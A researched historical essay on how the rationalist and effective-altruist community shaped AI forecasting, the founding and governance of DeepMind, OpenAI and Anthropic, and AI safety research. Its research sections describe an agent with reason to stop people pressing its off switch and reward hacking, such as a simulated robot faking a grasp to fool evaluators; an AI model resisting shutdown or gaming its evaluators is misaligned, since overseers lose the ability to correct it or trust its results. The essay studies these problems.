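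One problem with his argument is that people remember successes. When Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", he named Legg as someone who had been right, though he also named people who had been too bullish, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Matthews remembers three people from the 2015 conference who went on to important careers in AI. Someone who met the Extropians in 1995 might have remembered a nanotechnologist instead. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* warned in a comment that anyone who picks old predictions unsystematically will end up with the people who were right and the people who were spectacularly wrong. The two surveys avoid this, because everyone answered before the results were known, but they cover only a year or two.

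Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting either. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model put transformative AI in the 2050s, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy about 2025 therefore seems to be a poor guide to who is right about 2030, and probably a worse one to who is right about extinction.

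The larger difficulty in judging these forecasts is that capability and danger are separate questions. Legg and Yudkowsky both took AGI seriously decades before most scientists did, but Legg helped found a company to build it, while Yudkowsky wants a treaty to ban it. The forecast that powerful AI will cause extinction depends on three further claims: that the machines will have harmful goals, that people will fail to notice or correct them, and that the machines will defeat humanity. Benchmarks and revenue provide little evidence about any of these claims.

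Graders can mark only a few forecasts of harm, and these include both overestimates and underestimates. The nanotechnology catastrophe Yudkowsky forecast did not happen, and Kokotajlo overestimated propaganda. But AI Digest's readers underestimated biological risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training. The readers correctly expected the ratings for hacking and autonomous action to rise. The sample is too small to show whether the community exaggerates or understates danger.

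A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities can reasonably raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic thought there was a 10% chance of superhuman AI by 2040, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone if it came. The combined risk was 1%. If events since then persuade the sceptic that the first chance is 80%, the combined risk rises to 8%, even if the second estimate stays the same. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a person could take the danger much more seriously than in 2015 without accepting Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Near-certainty would require a much higher second estimate, and the forecasting record gives no reason to raise it that far.

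The record also makes superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI less reassuring. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI's progress more than almost anyone else. They should raise their estimate if it rested partly on the belief that powerful AI was far away, but these scores are not evidence against it if it rested on confidence that people would keep control.

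No one would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction, but some warnings now have dates close enough to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If November 2027 passes without a takeover, Christiano can fairly answer that he only called it possible. It would be easier to hold him to a probability, especially if he also named the lesser events he would expect first, such as an AI company losing control of its own systems.

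## What part did they play in founding and governing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

Some of the people who forecast AGI also helped to found the companies now trying to build it. The clearest case is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Around 2000 he worked for Webmind, Ben Goertzel's AI company in New York, and he later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. In 2008 he completed a doctoral thesis in Switzerland, *Machine Super Intelligence*, for which the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize, according to a copy of his Wikipedia entry. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease close behind. Legg clearly belonged to these circles, but for the other two laboratories the evidence ranges from published grants to a single remark on Twitter.

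### DeepMind

At University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had turned to neuroscience. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, and went to America to look for money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had helped to start the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference there, and was one of the institute's main donors.

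A Substack *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, retells how DeepMind gained Thiel as an investor through the 2010 Summit. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel. Mallaby's account fits what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since said about Yudkowsky's role.

The community gave two unknown researchers from London the chance to meet Thiel, one of the few rich people who would take them seriously, but the introduction alone did not secure an investment. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, with championing DeepMind when most investors thought AI was a dead end. Thiel, who encouraged his partners to make improbable bets, behaved like a venture capitalist rather than a believer in the singularity. A LessWrong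 *Book review* of Mallaby's biography adds that he liked DeepMind partly because it was so unfashionable, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky and gave money to his institute. He missed DeepMind's first funding round but joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Later accounts often describe him and Thiel as its original backers. In an online exchange headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn called the heading's claim "moderately misleading".

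The community had even less formal power over how DeepMind was run. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As a condition of the sale, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never said who sat on it. The founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. Legg stayed on as chief scientist and led the company's safety work, so his influence there has come through his job.

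### Bostrom's readers start OpenAI

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind and said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

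Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky, who ran what became Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. This acknowledgement, published ten months before OpenAI existed, is the best evidence that the community's ideas reached Altman directly. Critics have suggested that he adopted Bostrom's language to win over Musk, who was already using it. Even if he did, he expected that language to persuade Musk.

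In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, held a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Musk and the three founders of DeepMind attended. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google who later co-founded OpenAI, was also there, as were many participants in the Extropians' old debates, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Vinge. Participants signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, and Musk soon pledged $10 million for safety research. The conference made the subject respectable among people who could act on it, but nothing suggests that anyone planned OpenAI there, and Altman is not in the organisers' group photograph.

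The first documented proposal came four months later, and is public only because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. In an email on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and suggested a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. Musk has often given another reason for joining: Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, heard Page make the accusation at a party in 2015 and recounted it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

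Later emails show the same fear that one party would gain what Bostrom had called a decisive strategic advantage. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Hassabis might create one, and they told him that the control he was demanding would allow him to create one too. When Musk left in 2018, he wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

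At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, each side said it was upholding OpenAI's founding ideals. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Altman said that Musk had wanted profit and control. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Altman recalled that when they asked Musk who would inherit his control, Musk suggested his children.

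The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes another exhibit, a journal entry from November 2017 in which Brockman admitted that the company could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, months later. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm that year, provided he controlled it. The Miami Herald reported that Brockman's stake was worth close to $30 billion by the time of the trial.

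The verdict does not settle these questions, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It had been asked to consider whether the founders had created a charitable trust and then broken it, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The emails from 2015 to 2018 remain better evidence of motive than the testimony, because their writers were trying to persuade one another and not a court. The emails show that they took Bostrom's argument seriously and also wanted to be in charge.

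### What did Altman say about Yudkowsky?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

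People who want to show the rationalists' influence, whether to praise or to blame them, often quote Altman's remark. He was there at the time, and Mallaby's biography supports the part about DeepMind. The part about OpenAI is much vaguer. Altman didn't say what Yudkowsky had done or whom he had persuaded, and the reason given in the email of May 2015 for starting a laboratory was Google. Yudkowsky's ideas did reach both founders through Bostrom, who drew on them heavily. But Altman was also teasing Yudkowsky, who had been telling the public that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone, by crediting him with their success.

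Farrell (2025) exaggerates the remark in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, calling Yudkowsky an AI guru who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman had written only that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the peace prize. Altman's opinion also does not establish whether Yudkowsky accelerated anything.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

The firmest link between effective altruism and OpenAI is a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017. Open Philanthropy received no equity. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality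 basic research.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a laboratory at the front of the field would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible, since some breakthroughs might be dangerous to share, but it thought OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

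Some rationalists objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that the money could not matter much to OpenAI, which must instead have wanted the endorsement of a respected funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

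Hoffman was probably wrong about the money. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but the company later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. By those figures, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would be more than a fifth of the total. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million, not much more than Open Philanthropy's.

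OpenAI might have survived without the grant, which came more than a year after it was founded. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor describes Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. Another says that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Although the grant and the board seat are certain, their effect on OpenAI is mostly guesswork.

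Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined that autumn. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, was also a trustee of a leading effective altruist charity. By late 2023, two of OpenAI's six directors had clear ties to effective altruism.

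### Why did the board remove Altman?

On 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. They said in their announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). They gave no examples, and other people offered their own explanations. Many commentators blamed effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down. A widely repeated news report said that staff had warned the board of a powerful and possibly dangerous discovery called Q*.

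Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during the crisis, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a law firm that had investigated for OpenAI's new directors also attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about the safety of products or the pace of development.

The sworn evidence mostly supports them. Sutskever, who had no known connection with effective altruism, did more than anyone to start the process. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against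 one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss him. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner similarly described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, in her testimony.

Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had believed her without checking her stories with the other people involved, and he now says he learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

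The dispute over Altman's honesty was also about safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Harrison Dupré reports. McCauley feared that the non-profit board could no longer supervise the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). At the trial Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Directors who expected AGI had more reason than most to object to being misled. But none of this testimony describes an attempt to stop a particular model or slow research down.

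OpenAI's lawyers tried to suggest a more partisan motive. At the deposition, one of them asked Sutskever about the personal ties from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife and her brother at Anthropic. She also asked about two events after the dismissal. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors also spoke to the Amodeis about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter.

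In a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and said that the other directors had not supported a merger. Sutskever is not a neutral witness either, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Even by his account, the approach came after Altman's dismissal. It may show whom some directors trusted with AGI, but it is poor evidence that they dismissed Altman to benefit Anthropic.

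The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By then Sutskever had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Altman said the board was legally able to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

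### Anthropic's first backers

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has closer ties to effective altruism than DeepMind or OpenAI does. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had advised Open Philanthropy and had joined Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. Daniela Amodei is its president, and Karnofsky joined the staff in 2025.

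Anthropic's first money came from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn led a round of $124 million in 2021, and the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led a round of $580 million. About $500 million of it came from his companies. Dario Amodei later said that he had sold Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. After FTX collapsed that November, its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

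Company announcements and bankruptcy records document these investments clearly. At DeepMind, members of the community had made an introduction and bought a small stake. At Anthropic, people in or close to effective altruism led the first two funding rounds, before any large technology company had invested.

Anthropic has since distanced itself from the effective altruism label. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the terminology and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Critics found this hard to accept from someone married to one of the movement's leaders. Her answer may have been accurate about the company, which by then employed many people with no connection to the movement. It was also convenient, because after the FTX scandal the name was a liability for a firm that wanted to sell software to banks and governments.

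### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to give outsiders some power over the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them choose directors. The first five all came from effective altruism or circles close to it. By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, only one of them remained. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current trustees.

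| Trustee | Background | In 2023 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative; earlier at GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded | Yes | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Yes | No |
| Zach Robinson | Head of an effective altruist charity | Yes | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of a global health charity that GiveWell supported | Yes | No |
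| Jason Matheny | Head of the think tank RAND; earlier at Bostrom's institute | Yes | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | No | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and government adviser | No | Yes |

The fifth seat is empty. The Trust owns a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no expiry date but lets the Trust elect a majority of the board. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

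The seven founders jointly own another special share, Class F, through a holding company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. While all seven remain in the holding company, any four who agree can win an ordinary vote against every other shareholder. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this control. The control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

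On paper, the Trust could win a quarrel with the founders, because it controls the board and the board can dismiss a chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience at OpenAI supports his doubts, since its directors also had clear authority until the staff refused to accept their decision. But a former central banker and a security expert may be harder to dismiss as zealots than Toner and McCauley were.

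The Trust is meant to protect a loosely worded promise. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's corporate documents and found that the company's legal purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit", which sounds more like effective altruism but is no easier to enforce. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that the filing leaves the company leeway, just as the sale of shares brings new pressure for profit.

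### Google, Microsoft and the deep-learning researchers

A history that follows only these links makes the community look more important than it was. Most of the money came from elsewhere.

| Laboratory | Early money from the community and its allies | Larger sums from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Founders Fund from 2010; Tallinn, for about 1% | Google paid about £400 million in 2014 and in 2019 wrote off £1.1 billion of debt |
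| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy | About $13 billion from Microsoft from 2019 |
| Anthropic | Rounds of $124 million and $580 million | Most of the $141 billion raised by October 2026, with Amazon and Google among the large investors |

Anthropic's two early rounds come to half of one per cent of the total Mowshowitz gives for the company. The early investors took much more risk, and without them there might have been no company for Amazon and Google to back. But they could not have paid for what followed. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computers and infrastructure in the filing. No philanthropist has that much to spend, so a laboratory on this scale must satisfy investors and customers. Microsoft's chief executive testified that his company had aimed for a return of $92 billion on OpenAI,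 according to the Miami Herald.

The central technical ideas came from university and company researchers, not from the Extropians or LessWrong. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, showed with AlexNet how well a large neural network could recognise images. Google had started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, the year before, and Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013. The companies were competing for deep-learning researchers with very large salaries before OpenAI existed. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky had hoped for AI whose workings its makers understood, but the laboratories his readers helped to start built systems that their makers did not fully understand.

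## What did they contribute to AI research?

People from these circles gave AI research some of its vocabulary, posed several of the problems studied in AI safety, and helped develop a method that companies now use to train chatbots. Other researchers developed neural networks.

### The phrase "artificial general intelligence"

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Foresight Institute's 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He worried about an arms race, because if self-copying factories could multiply a country's weapons within days, its rivals would be under pressure to strike first. Gubrud cited Vinge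 and Moravec but did not share the Extropians' politics. He wanted a single international security system, and thought that people who hoped to escape into space before the war were fooling themselves.

Few people noticed the phrase in Gubrud's paper. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for suggestions and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The dates are uncertain, as a workshop talk summarised in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) puts Legg's suggestion in 2001, and Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005 while IBM dates it to 2007.

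Kurzweil already had a term for much the same thing, "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue. Philosophers also used the term for a different claim, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Legg and Goertzel contributed a name for a goal as old as AI research. The name was useful in the 2000s, when most researchers worked on narrow tasks and the few with broader aims had trouble finding one another. It never acquired a fixed meaning. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions. Goertzel's, from 2014, is about how well a system generalises across goals and contexts. OpenAI's is about "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer to Gubrud's, since both depend on whose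 jobs the machine could do. According to news reports cited in the same paper, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profits.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg wanted a definition precise enough for mathematics. He and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying about 70 existing definitions, they condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned each part of the sentence into a symbol:

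Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or an examination. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

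The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for assuming that the simplest explanation of their observations is probably right. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next.

By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, but fails in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

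Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness proposed a rough substitute for the formula that could be used to test real agents.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter replied that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of a million, and the environments with the shortest descriptions dominate the sum. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a suitable choice of language can make any program optimal, which Hutter and his student Jan Leike had proved in 2015.

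So the formula cannot rank real systems objectively, but it influenced how people think about them. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as skill at acquiring new skills, builds on it. The formula also separates ability from purpose, much as the orthogonality thesis does. An agent scores well by getting whatever its environment rewards, whether or not that is good for anybody.

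### MIRI's mathematics

Yudkowsky's early essays on friendly AI contained many arguments but little that a mathematician could check. MIRI tried to supply the mathematics. Its 2014 research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", helped to popularise the word "alignment". In it, MIRI's researchers asked how an ideal agent should reason if it is part of the world it reasons about, cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, and may design a smarter successor. They thought that nobody could make a superintelligence safe without first understanding these questions, just as nobody could aim a rocket at the moon without a theory of gravity.

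One problem they studied was how to build an agent that lets people switch it off, a property they called corrigibility. An agent that expects ten points for finishing its task and none if someone presses the off switch has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If its designers award twenty points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong had suggested adjusting the award so that the agent expects the same score either way. But such an agent also has no reason to repair the switch when it breaks, or to build successors that obey it. In a 2015 paper, Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, examined several such schemes and found none that met all their requirements.

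MIRI's best-known positive result, "Logical Induction" (2016), is about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it can't usefully estimate the chance that a conjecture is true. MIRI's researchers described an algorithm that sets prices for mathematical statements, much as Hanson's betting markets do for events. The prices work as probabilities, and no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm is far too slow to use. But Open Philanthropy cited a very favourable review of the paper by a respected outside machine-learning researcher as one reason for increasing its funding for MIRI in 2017.

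None of these results showed how to train a neural network safely. They describe agents with explicitly written goals and reasoning, but developers were making progress with networks whose goals nobody writes down. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that involved more software engineering, and kept most of it secret in case the results helped people build dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that this programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it put public communication and policy ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more powerful systems.

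MIRI set out to learn how to build a safe superintelligence, and by that standard its programme failed. Its members would add that nobody else has learned how either. MIRI's indirect influence is harder to assess, because some of the people who worked with it took its questions to AI laboratories and answered them with other methods.

### Problems that engineers could test

In the summer of 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three co-authors restated the subject for engineers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

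| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | The goal left out things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The goal could be met by cheating |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot keep asking whose it is | Checking every decision costs too much |
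| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | It learned by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office | The world differed from its training |

Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from the older discussion. They thought talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and they described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and as having little application to modern machine learning.

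"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" nevertheless took several problems from this earlier work. Its section on side effects cites a 2012 post by Armstrong as an informal discussion of "low impact agents". It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of its own reward signal. Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 about a machine seizing control of its reward button. The grant programme that the Future of Life Institute set up with Musk's money supported Christiano's share of the work, and the acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky, Toby Ord and several people who had worked with MIRI.

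"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) changed the standard for an answer to a safety problem by proposing experiments that could test it. In one example, a robot might knock over a vase while moving a box. Its designer could penalise it for any change to the room, but then it would try to stop other people from moving things too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A graduate student with no opinion about superintelligence could work on such problems.

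Other engineers had already worked on such problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites earlier research on safe exploration, proofs that an aircraft collision-avoidance system works correctly, and a 1990s proposal to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. The paper combined two bodies of work whose researchers had paid little attention to each other. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), critics call the result a commonly cited taxonomy, but argue from real cases that it leaves out important parts of how accidents happen.

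### Learning from human preferences

The community's clearest contribution to everyday AI began as an answer to one of these problems. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg even if they would struggle to write down a formula for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how a system could learn a goal from people's judgements. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in explaining why badly chosen goals are a concern. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Legg and Amodei.

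Christiano is the most direct link between this method and MIRI. In 2013, as a graduate student, he wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on AI safety, notes that he earned a doctorate in learning theory, later led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, and held a position at Bostrom's institute. Leike had come to the subject through Hutter's theory of ideal agents.

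In their method, an agent starts by acting more or less at random in a video game or a simulated robot's body. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a score, and the chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B depends on the difference between their totals:

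P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%. When a person picks the clip with the lower score, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely. Meanwhile, the agent practises, using the predicted score as its reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

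The reward model is useful because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody will watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues needed people's judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had been able to write a good reward formula.

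People kept comparing new clips partly to stop the agent from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But people could be fooled too, so the method could train a system to do things they approved of but did not want. OpenAI reported that one simulated robot, being trained to grasp an object, learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it.

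### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI next applied the method to language models, at first to control style and summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to GPT-3. A model trained only to predict text from the internet may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on about 31,000 requests to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

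The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original, which had 175 billion. When working from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on tests of bias.

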